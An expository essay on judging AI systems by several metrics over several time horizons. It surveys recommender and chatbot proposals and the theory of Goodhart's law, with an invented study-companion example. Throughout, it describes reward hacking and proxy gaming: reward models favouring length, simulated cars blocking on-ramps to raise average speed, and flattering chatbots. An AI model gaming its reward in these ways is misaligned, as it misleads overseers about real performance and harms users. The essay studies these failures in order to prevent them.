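# Judging AI by several metrics over several time horizons: proposals, evidence and failure modes

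## What a layered objective is and who has proposed one

A layered objective uses several measures to judge an AI system's effects over several lengths of time. For example, a designer might ask whether people liked an answer today, whether it helped them over the next few months, and whether their lives went better over the next few years. The idea comes partly from work on recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Several groups have recently proposed versions of it for chatbots. Proponents hope that a system that must do well on all the measures cannot succeed by inflating one of them.

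### The trouble with a single metric

Most AI uses optimisation. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) explains that a designer supplies an objective function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and the system searches for the outcome with the highest number. The search does not necessarily preserve anything the function leaves out.

Early recommender systems often ranked items by how likely a user was to click on them, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. A metric is a quantity that someone measures, such as a click count, a rating, a test score or a survey answer. An index is a single number calculated from one or more metrics by a stated rule. The true objective is what the designers actually want (for a recommender system, presumably articles worth reading), and a proxy is a metric or index that stands in for it. Clickbait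 is the standard example of gaming, which means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective, whether or not anyone intends it.

A proxy also tends to stop tracking the true objective once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of schools, where instructors teach to the test once scores decide which pupils move up, so the same score no longer means what it did before.

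Replacing one proxy metric with another can shift the harm to somewhere less visible. Looking for a better metric than clicks, some companies replaced or supplemented them with dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify.

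The chatbot counterpart of the click is the human rating, which developers use as part of training. The usual method has three steps. First, people see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Second, developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which scores any reply by predicting how much raters would like it. Third, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The third step needs no human involvement, so training pushes towards high scores, and towards real approval only as far as the scores predict it. Reward hacking occurs when a trained system's measured reward keeps rising while its performance on the true objective falls.

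Even a perfect reward model would leave a problem of timing. A measure's horizon is how long after an action its effects still count. When a rater compares two replies, the horizon is about a minute. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer is not wrong on any given evening, and a rater would probably prefer it. But when it is repeated for weeks, the user puts off looking honestly at the situation, and no evaluation of single replies penalises that.

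### A study companion and four ways to score it

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that helps students with their coursework and judges it by three metrics. The first is students' satisfaction over one month, based on their ratings after each session. The second is their self-reported progress over six months. The third is their life satisfaction over three years.

Life satisfaction is a form of subjective wellbeing, which is how people rate or report their own lives and feelings. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days, on a scale from 0 to 10. Stray favours it because it correlates with how people make major life decisions and is similarly reliable across cultures, although survey answers in general shift with wording and context.

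Suppose the company now has three versions to choose from. The Answerer gives students finished solutions, the Tutor makes them try first, and the Driller sets them an exhausting number of exercises. The table shows invented scores for each version, with every index rescaled to 0–100, and the result under each of four aggregation rules. An aggregation rule turns several indices into one decision or one training signal.

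| Version | Satisfaction (1 month) | Progress (6 months) | Life satisfaction (3 years) | Weighted sum | Worst-of | Floors | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 90 | 40 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tutor | 65 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 195 |
| Driller | 45 | 85 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 85 | 185 |

A weighted sum multiplies each index by a fixed weight and adds the results. The column uses 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.2 for each of the others, and the Answerer wins. With these weights, one extra point of satisfaction makes up for three lost points of progress. With equal weights, the Tutor would win. Either way, a large enough gain on one index can offset a collapse on another, even though the scheme is meant to prevent that.

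The worst-of rule scores a version by its lowest index, so the Tutor wins with 60. Making the Answerer even more pleasant would not raise its score, which stays at 40 until progress improves. The rule's drawback is that it depends heavily on how the indices are scaled. If students report low life satisfaction for reasons unrelated to their homework, that index is always the lowest, and the company ends up judging versions by the single metric it can influence least.

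A floor is a minimum that an index must reach regardless of the others. In this example, the company maximises progress but requires at least 40 on both satisfaction and life satisfaction. All three versions pass, and the Driller wins with a progress score of 85. Raising the satisfaction floor to 50 would rule out the Driller. A floor doesn't prevent declines that stay above it, so with the floor at 40, the company would accept a fall in satisfaction from 65 to 45.

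A gate counts secondary indices only if a primary one is satisfied. In the last column, progress always counts, and the other two indices count only once progress reaches 60. The Answerer scores only its 40 for progress, and the Tutor wins. Enjoyment cannot make up for a lack of progress. But the gate is only as reliable as its primary metric, and progress here is self-reported. A companion that made students feel they had learnt a great deal would pass the gate as easily as one that taught them something.

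On the same data, each of the three versions wins under at least one of the four rules. So saying that a system "balances" several metrics is not very informative without stating which rule it uses.

Companies already use at least two of these rules. According to Stray and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, a recommender's final score for an item is typically a weighted combination (or some other function) of the predicted chances of various user responses, plus signals such as the credibility of the source. Product teams also set numeric "guardrails", which limit how much a later change may lower a given metric, so the floor moves with the metric's current level.

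### Training, selecting, auditing

The company must also decide when to use the indices. It can train on them, using the combined score as the model's reward. It can select with them, training several versions some other way and releasing the one that scores best. Or it can audit with them, measuring and publishing the indices after release without using the results in training.

Training, selection and auditing differ mainly in how strongly they optimise for the score. Training may involve a vast number of small adjustments, each towards a higher score, so any gap between the proxy and the true objective has many chances to open. Selecting among three finished versions optimises much less. An audit optimises least, and for the same reason it changes least, because someone still has to act if the Answerer turns out to be bad for students.

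The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues makes a similar distinction for recommender systems. Designers can add a measure as an extra training objective, track it and prefer to launch changes that improve it, or apply it at serving time by removing or reordering items before the user sees them. These uses can overlap, however. Stray treats management by numbers as a form of optimisation, and if the study-companion team's bonuses depend on the published audit, the team will start choosing changes that improve the audit's results.

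Timing also limits the choice, because nobody can train this year's companion on life satisfaction three years from now. The company needs a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. In a related method, recommender companies survey a small fraction of users, train a model to predict how any user would answer, and use the predictions in ranking. Stray and colleagues regard this as an emerging method for aligning recommenders with human values, but caution that the predictions are themselves proxies, which designers must keep checking against real answers. The three-year layer of the study companion would therefore enter training as a prediction of a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for how the user's life is going.

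### The proposals

The earliest proposals come from work on recommender systems. In 2020 Jonathan Stray, then at the Partnership on AI (a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups), suggested that companies build community wellbeing metrics into both their algorithms and their management. His post on the Partnership's blog that year, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, laid out five steps. The company first picks a wellbeing metric, involving the people affected. It then defines a proxy that it can collect and can estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced. Next, it makes the proxy a performance measure for the team. The team may then write the proxy into the objective function. Finally, the company keeps re-examining the metric as conditions change.

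Stray points to existing collections of metrics such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which includes rooms per person, air pollution, voter turnout and life satisfaction. He sets no fixed time horizons and advises companies to pick short-term metrics that they think drive longer-term outcomes. He also sets no fixed rule for combining metrics. In one example he discusses, researchers built a model of each stakeholder group's preferences for a food-donation service, which used the models' rankings as votes to decide which charity got each delivery.

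Stray relies on changing the metrics, rather than layering them, to protect against gaming. He writes that causal methods may help to design metrics that resist gaming, but that monitoring the metrics continuously and changing them is more robust. Humans supervise these systems and can alter the objective when it goes wrong. This is sensible for a click count, where trouble may show up within weeks, but less reassuring for the study companion's third index, where the first sign that the metric has failed could come after three years of students have used it.

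His later work with others covers time horizons in more detail. In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it all matched their goals. This would add a one-month layer to the immediate one. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues observe that most deployed recommenders still predict only the immediate response to the next set of items, while users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change. They list long-term wellbeing, over months to years, as a major open problem.

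IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from the engineers' standards body IEEE, belongs to the same family. As Stray describes it, the document gathers existing indicators for technical teams from the OECD, the United Nations, the World Health Organization, the World Values Survey and others. It also proposes measuring wellbeing among users and non-users, before and after a change to the algorithm, and comparing how much each group moved. If users' life satisfaction rises by two points and non-users' by one and a half, the estimated effect is half a point. This assumes the two groups would have moved by the same amount without the change to the algorithm, and people who take up a study companion may well differ from those who don't. In the terms used here, IEEE 7010 is a tool for auditing. The horizon is however long the team waits before measuring again, and the protection comes from using measures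 that experts have already debated at length.

Amanda Ngo's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* relies more directly than the other proposals on having many metrics. People rate a chatbot after each interaction, and a public dashboard ranks AI applications by the results. The questions come from rival theories of wellbeing and cover how the interaction made the person feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they were trying to do. Ngo argues that tracking more metrics makes it more likely that the weaknesses and edge cases of any single one will be covered. That holds only to the extent that the metrics fail in different cases. Here the same person answers all the questions just after the same conversation, so a chatbot that charms its users could raise all the ratings at once.

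The dashboard also covers only one time horizon. Ngo says that data following people over many years would be ideal but is hard to get, and calls self-reports after single interactions a "sweet spot" between what is easy to collect and what matters. That may be right, but the design includes no long-term measurements, even though the subtitle describes optimising AI for long-term wellbeing.

In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Ngo and the AI researcher Joel Lehman later took a different, perhaps more guarded, approach to measurement. They want a diversity of metrics, which they call "metric federalism", with measures at four levels: what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it, and what happens to them as a result. For autonomy, this could mean testing whether a model can tell what a person is trying to achieve, whether it asks questions instead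 of handing over answers, whether people use it to help with tasks they find meaningful or to automate them away, and whether they end up feeling empowered. Evidence should link each level to the ones above and below. Measuring at several levels can reveal problems that a single level would miss, since a charming chatbot could score well on users' feelings but still fail the behavioural test.

Their chief safeguard is that the measures should not be direct optimisation targets and that people should revise them as flaws appear. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the programme. Ngo's dashboard is meant to push companies to optimise for wellbeing, and the essay itself calls for extending training on human ratings to account for long-term growth and autonomy. Any measure that shapes the reward is an optimisation target. Developers could perhaps resolve the conflict by training on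 some measures and reserving others for audit, but the essay does not work this out.

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to chatbots. In one, Anderson and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users of the new mode would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Providers would measure outcomes including regret, progress towards goals, self-regulation, relationships and the accuracy of people's beliefs, over days, weeks or longer. They would use follow-up questions first for evaluation and only later, where validated, for training.

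They describe three kinds of training signal, ordered from least to most resources required. The first is based on features of single replies that psychology links to wellbeing, such as whether a reply keeps emotional support separate from agreement. The second comes from a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, so that training can use the forecast as an early reward. The third comes from comparing whole conversations and favoring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting for the outcome. The first two are surrogates, so someone has to show that they predict the outcomes they stand in for.

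Anderson and colleagues come closest to a definite rule for combining metrics, which is a weighted sum with floors. They would treat helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency as separate targets, with weights that depend on context and the chosen role. They would also set explicit bounds on unjustified agreement, manipulation and the encouragement of escalation. They claim fairly modest protection from this, namely that longer-term signals can register harms that a single label misses and that the bounds limit the worst failures. They offer no argument that an optimiser could not game the whole set.

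In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call for treating alignment (getting AI systems to act as people want) as "a multi-objective optimization problem across time". They contrast AI's immediate value with possible later harms for four facets of wellbeing: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency. For cognitive capacity, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. Their time horizons range from a single conversation to years, and their scope ranges from one person to whole professions. They don't specify an index for each horizon or a rule for combining them.

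The paper's history of recommender companies may be its most useful part for judging layered objectives. These companies moved from clicks to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention and sustained engagement. Denton and colleagues point out that such metrics often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse. Using a longer horizon doesn't fix a bad metric, since a study companion that students used compulsively would still score well on three-year retention.

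### What the proposers themselves doubt

None of these authors thinks the scheme is easy, and their doubts overlap a good deal.

Delay is the most practical of them. Lehman and Ngo care about wellbeing over years and decades, but note that nobody can wait decades for feedback on a model. They suggest using validated short-term proxies, such as the quality of close relationships, together with existing long-run data and the judgement of counsellors and therapists. Anderson and colleagues add that late feedback is sparse and noisy, and that training tends to favour dense signals. If the study companion gets a satisfaction rating after every session and a life-satisfaction answer once in three years, the session ratings could dominate what the model learns even if the weights look fair.

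Long-term outcomes are also hard to attribute to an AI, because over three years a student may move city, fall in love, change course and lose a parent. Denton and colleagues say that diary studies and panels, the established ways to follow people over time, scale poorly, and that researchers struggle to trace later outcomes to particular behaviours of a model. Collecting more data about people's lives would help, but if done carelessly it would amount to surveillance. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk and ask for minimal, opt-in follow-ups. They argue that the present alternative, optimising for engagement, also shapes people's lives and that nobody audits it. This is a fair argument for collecting some follow-up data, but it does not show that the data will be good enough to train on.

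A second doubt concerns whose welfare counts. Every index of the study companion measures only the student who uses it, not the classmate whose group project the Answerer quietly wrote. Stray stresses that a community's wellbeing is more than the sum of its members' satisfaction, and that any definition of the community is a choice about who counts. He wants the people affected to help choose the metrics, but admits in the Partnership on AI post that it is not obvious how a platform would ask a billion users what to optimise for. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to others and check whether some groups get more flattery or more challenge than others.

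Another concern is paternalism. If an objective overrules what people want now for the sake of what they will be glad of later, somebody has to decide what that is. Lehman and Ngo warn that a wellbeing measure that leaves out autonomy could produce systems that make people happy by taking choices away from them. Denton and colleagues note that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures, and do not want a single fixed conception of welfare to replace immediate preferences. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent, though they grant that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. Users opt in to a mode in which the assistant briefly explains why it disagrees, and they can overrule it or leave the mode. However, the people who most enjoy being agreed with seem the least likely to opt in.

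None of these works reports building and testing a system with all three layers, though parts of one exist. Stray documented in 2020 that Facebook and YouTube had added survey-based measures to their recommenders, but neither company had then published the effects on wellbeing. He also found no published example of the test design in IEEE 7010. Ngo released her dashboard as a working tool, but it has a single short horizon. Anderson et al. and Denton et al. argue for a direction of research, and neither paper includes a trained model.

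## What theory says about combining imperfect metrics

The proposals for layered objectives rest on the hope that several imperfect metrics are harder to game than one. Most theoretical work on Goodhart's law concerns a single proxy, but much of it extends to several with a little arithmetic. Broadly, adding metrics helps a lot when they fail independently but little when they fail together, and it doesn't protect anything that all of them omit.

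### Four ways a metric can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They analyse a single metric and remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. That seems broadly right, but adding a second metric helps much more against some of the mechanisms than against others.

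Regressional Goodhart occurs because an inexact metric equals the true value plus some noise, so the options with the highest scores tend to have both a high true value and noise that raised their score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A tall recruit is probably better than a short one, but by less than the difference in height suggests. Adding a second metric, such as shooting accuracy, helps because few players will score misleadingly high on both.

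Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A sturdier gauge would solve the problem, but a second one of the same design would fail in the same winds. For the study companion, hours of practice might track learning well among students who practise one to five hours a week, but badly among those the Driller keeps practising for twenty. Satisfaction ratings could reveal this if exhausted students marked the companion down. So the second metric has to keep working where the first one fails, and data from the ordinary range can't show whether it will.

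In causal Goodhart, intervening changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests whose scores are correlated because the same traits help pupils with both. If a teacher then trains general test-taking skills, pupils can do better on both tests without knowing more of the subject, so the second test gives little protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar problem for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A second reward model trained on the same ratings would probably favour length too, but a check on whether students who used the chatbot can solve the next problem unaided probably wouldn't.

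In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals responds to the metric. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Counting snakebites as well might have exposed the breeders. But an agent that knows about both metrics can aim at both, and a strong enough search may find options that score well on every metric without serving the intended goal. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because they thought the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating their results to stronger models.

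### How much averaging helps

The regressional case is simple to calculate. Suppose the true value V of the available options follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The company has k metrics, each equal to V plus an error. The errors also follow bell curves, with mean 0 and variance s, and are independent of V. Any two errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

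Averaging the metrics leaves V as it was and averages the errors. The sum of k errors has variance ks, from the errors themselves, plus k(k − 1)rs, from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the averaged error = s[(1 − r)/k + r]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the company adds metrics, and the second doesn't. To predict true value from the averaged score, one multiplies the score by the share of its variance that comes from V:

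expected true value per point of score = 1 / (1 + s[(1 − r)/k + r])

If s = 4, each metric contains four times as much noise as signal. With a single metric, an option that scores ten points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. The table gives the expected true value per point for larger sets of metrics.

| Metrics averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
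| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Three metrics with independent errors more than double the figure. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three metrics raise it only to 0.27, and adding more can't raise it above 0.33, which two independent metrics would reach. In general, an unlimited number of metrics whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to 1/r independent ones.

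The gain from selection is a bit less stark. If the company builds 100 versions and releases the one with the highest average score, that version's expected true value is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean with one metric, 1.6 with three independent metrics and 1.3 with three whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Perfect measurement would give 2.5. So even poor metrics are worth having, provided their errors are no worse than ordinary noise.

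For the study companion, r could be high because satisfaction and self-reported progress both come from the same student. Measurements taken years apart can share errors too. A test of unaided work would also have errors, for instance because some students are nervous in exams, but there is less reason to expect these errors to match those in a satisfaction rating.

Metrics whose errors tend to go in opposite directions are better still. Satisfaction probably overrates companions that make life easy, while a count of completed exercises overrates gruelling ones. If the errors of two metrics have a correlation of r = −0.5, the expected true value per point is 0.50, which is higher than with three metrics whose errors are independent. When a company chooses a second metric, the direction of the metric's errors may matter more than its accuracy.

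Adding a metric can also make the combined score less accurate. Suppose the company averages its one metric, with error variance 4, equally with an independent but much noisier one, with error variance 16. The variance of the averaged error rises to 5, and the expected true value per point falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Weighting the better metric four to one would raise the expected true value per point to 0.24. But setting those weights requires knowing how noisy each metric is, which is hard to estimate when nobody observes the true value.

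### Rare but enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely unlikely when errors follow a bell curve. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on which kind of error the proxy has.

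One of their models of optimisation accepts only options that score above a threshold, which is then raised. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value falls back to that of an option picked at random, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from real merit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true value's, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value.

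Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a chatbot in training for drifting away from the model it started as. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each reply. Suppose the new model gives a reply with an extremely high score t, but only with probability c/t. That adds about c to its average reward. Kwa and colleagues show that, when tails are heavy, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the penalty shrinks with it. The model's average reward can therefore rise by any amount while it behaves almost exactly as before, with no gain in true value.

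Averaging several metrics doesn't remove a heavy tail. Suppose that each of three independent errors exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t². Their average exceeds t when their sum exceeds 3t, which usually happens because a single error is extreme. The probability is therefore about 3 × 1/(3t)², or 1/(3t²). This is a third of the probability for one metric, but it shrinks no faster as t grows. Under the worst-of rule, all three errors must exceed t, which has probability 1/t⁶. An error above 10 has a chance of 1 in 100 with one metric, about 1 in 300 with the average and 1 in a million with the lowest of the three.

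This is probably the best theoretical argument for scoring an action by its lowest index, but it requires the indices to have independent errors. If a student's charming manner inflates the score of every answer, it inflates the lowest score too, and that score keeps the heavy tail of the shared error.

Taking the lowest of several heavy-tailed errors never produces a light tail, however many metrics the company adds. With the 1/t⁶ tail and a true value that follows a bell curve, extreme enough selection still yields options with ordinary true value, though this takes much stronger selection. The worst-of score works better if the true value also has a heavy tail. If the true value exceeds t with probability 1/t⁴, the highest worst-of scores mostly reflect true value, whereas the highest averaged scores mostly reflect error.

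When errors are normally distributed, the worst-of rule is less accurate than averaging. For three independent errors with variance 4, the lowest has a variance of about 2.2, while the average has a variance of about 1.3. A company that uses the worst-of rule gives up some accuracy on ordinary options in exchange for protection against extreme ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by using two open models, one small and one medium-sized, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly bell-shaped, and a search for texts with extremely high scores found none high enough to matter. They could not search every possible text, however, and they expect that future sources of reward may behave differently. Capping the reward would also prevent the catastrophe, although it would leave a trading system with no incentive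 to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A life-satisfaction scale is already capped at 10, but minutes of use are not capped.

Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this independence doesn't hold in practice. They offer its absence as one explanation of why Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the metric has large errors that average zero for ordinary options, and no errors for exceptional ones. Ordinary options with large positive errors then get the highest scores. A second metric would help only if it were more reliable on those ordinary options.

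### What the metrics leave out

So far, each metric has measured the whole true objective with some noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead studies the case where the metrics are perfectly accurate but some are missing.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer includes only some of the attributes in the objective, and the system improves those step by step. If the system converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the system can lower any omitted attribute still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

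Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When they optimised for any two attributes, the true objective eventually fell below its starting level.

For example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for wellbeing, for a total of 18. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises one attribute ends with a total of 10, one that maximises two ends with 14.1, and one that maximises three ends with 17.3. Each added metric improves the outcome, but even with three of the four, the total is lower than at the start and the fourth attribute is at zero.

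The general theorem needs two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, which holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or rising costs. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The model also doesn't allow unmeasured attributes to improve as by-products. A student's confidence might grow with their progress even if nobody measured confidence, but in the model anything unmeasured is only a resource to use up.

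If the theorem is even roughly right about real systems, it gives a reason to include a broad index such as life satisfaction. A student who is losing sleep and friends may report lower life satisfaction, even if the designers never thought to list either. But the index is noisy, because life satisfaction also depends on many things unrelated to the companion.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the named attributes is a real gain. They admit this is difficult, because the system would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Floors resemble this remedy but protect only what the company measures.

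The other remedy is to review the objective at regular intervals. Each time, a person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. If the system may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the system lowers attributes the proxy omits only in order to raise those it includes, the person can do better by including the attributes that matter most at the margin. Any gain on those attributes is a true gain, provided the world stays close to its current state.

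In the four-attribute example, those are revenue and engagement, which start lowest. As they rise, diversity and wellbeing fall, and if each pair moves together, all four meet at 5. If the person stops the system there, the total is 20. If the system kept optimizing the same two metrics, the total would fall to 14.1. This supports Stray's view that changing the metrics is a more robust defence than picking good ones. But the person has to find out early enough how the omitted attributes are doing.

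### Unhackable proxies and correlated ones

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) address whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise, regardless of how the optimiser works. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

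They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen.

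That success depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also choose a policy that has a 90% chance of cleaning the attic. The proxy gives that policy 0.9 points and gives cleaning only the kitchen 0, while the true values are 0.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the system can choose freely among policies that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

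A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the theorem applies to it. Adding more metrics does not make the sum unhackable unless the sum reproduces the true ranking. The worst-of rule, applied to a policy's average results, is not a reward in this sense, so the theorem does not cover it, but that does not show the rule is safe.

The theorem has an exception. If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some informative proxy is unhackable without matching the true reward exactly. A company choosing among three finished study companions is in this position. However, the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the company would have to know the true ranking to be sure it had found one.

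Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even when training would hardly ever find the policies that make it so. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces, rather than agree with it everywhere. The base policy could be ordinary human driving, or a chatbot before reward training. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

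In one traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes under normal driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learnt to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely but meant the cars on the ramps never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly things can go. Write c for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and D for a measure (the chi-squared divergence) of how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. With gains in standard deviations,

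true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × D)]

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is truly better than the base policy. This suggests rewarding the proxy gain and penalising departure from the base policy, with a penalty proportional to √(1 − c²). The penalty is smaller for better metrics, so they allow the new policy to depart further from the base policy.

Extra metrics don't reduce the penalty very much. Under the error model above, averaging three independent metrics raises c from 0.45 to 0.65, which lowers the penalty's multiplier from 0.89 to 0.76. If the metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier falls only to 0.85. On this account, staying close to known behaviour provides much of the protection, and extra metrics supplement it.

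Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. Without it, training on the proxy left the true reward below the base policy's in all five. In the chatbot test, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, that score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with their penalty and 16.8 with the usual KL penalty. These results are for the best strength of each penalty, which a developer who cannot observe the true reward would have more trouble finding.

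*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a proxy backfires by training policies in thousands of small artificial environments. Each proxy blended the true reward with a random one, in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. That rate depends on the environments and blends chosen, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but it shows that a hackable proxy often does no harm. The paper also proposes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall, and a way to train for the worst case when designers are unsure what the true reward is.

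### Whether every rule is a weighted sum in disguise

Another argument suggests that the choice between aggregation rules matters less than it seems. An option is efficient if no other option does at least as well on every index and better on at least one. A sensible rule should pick an efficient option, since otherwise the company could have improved on one index without doing worse on any other. Under one condition, every efficient option also maximises some weighted sum of the indices.

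To see why, we can plot each option as a point, with one axis for each index. The condition is that the set of points is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two options is also an option. We can then draw a flat surface through any efficient point with no options beyond it. The tilt of the surface gives each index a non-negative weight, and no option has a higher sum under those weights than the efficient one. If a worst-of rule or a set of floors picks that option, a company could also have reached it by maximizing the weighted sum.

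Reinforcement learning often meets the convexity condition. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These descriptions form a convex set, and the average reward is a linear function on it. With several rewards, the achievable combinations of average rewards therefore also form a convex set.

The study companion example shows what happens without convexity. In a version with only satisfaction and progress, the Tutor is slightly worse than before, scoring 65 for satisfaction and 60 for progress. The Answerer still scores 90 and 40, and the Driller 45 and 85. The worst-of rule picks the Tutor, but no weighted sum does. The Answerer wins if satisfaction has more than half the weight, and the Driller wins if it has less, so a tiny change in the weights near that point can flip the result from one extreme to the other.

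If the company gives half the students the Answerer and the other half the Driller, satisfaction averages 67.5 and progress averages 62.5, both higher than with the Tutor. Allowing such mixtures makes the set of options convex again, and the Tutor is no longer efficient. But half the students now have their homework done for them, and the rest are exhausted. The equivalence holds for averages over students, so a company that wants each student to do tolerably well has to apply its floors or its worst-of rule to individuals.

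Even when a weighted sum can pick the same option as the worst-of rule, the weights needed to do so depend on which options exist. With its original progress score of 70, the Tutor is also the choice of an equally weighted sum. If a new version then scored 120 for satisfaction, on an uncapped scale, and 20 for progress, the equally weighted sum would switch to it, whereas the worst-of rule would keep the Tutor. Cutting the weight on satisfaction to 0.45 would make the sum pick the Tutor again, but the company would learn that only after seeing the new version. During training, the optimiser keeps discovering options, so a fixed weighted sum and a worst-of rule can behave very differently. The weights alone also don't determine which reward training will raise, because training can favour whichever is easiest to raise.

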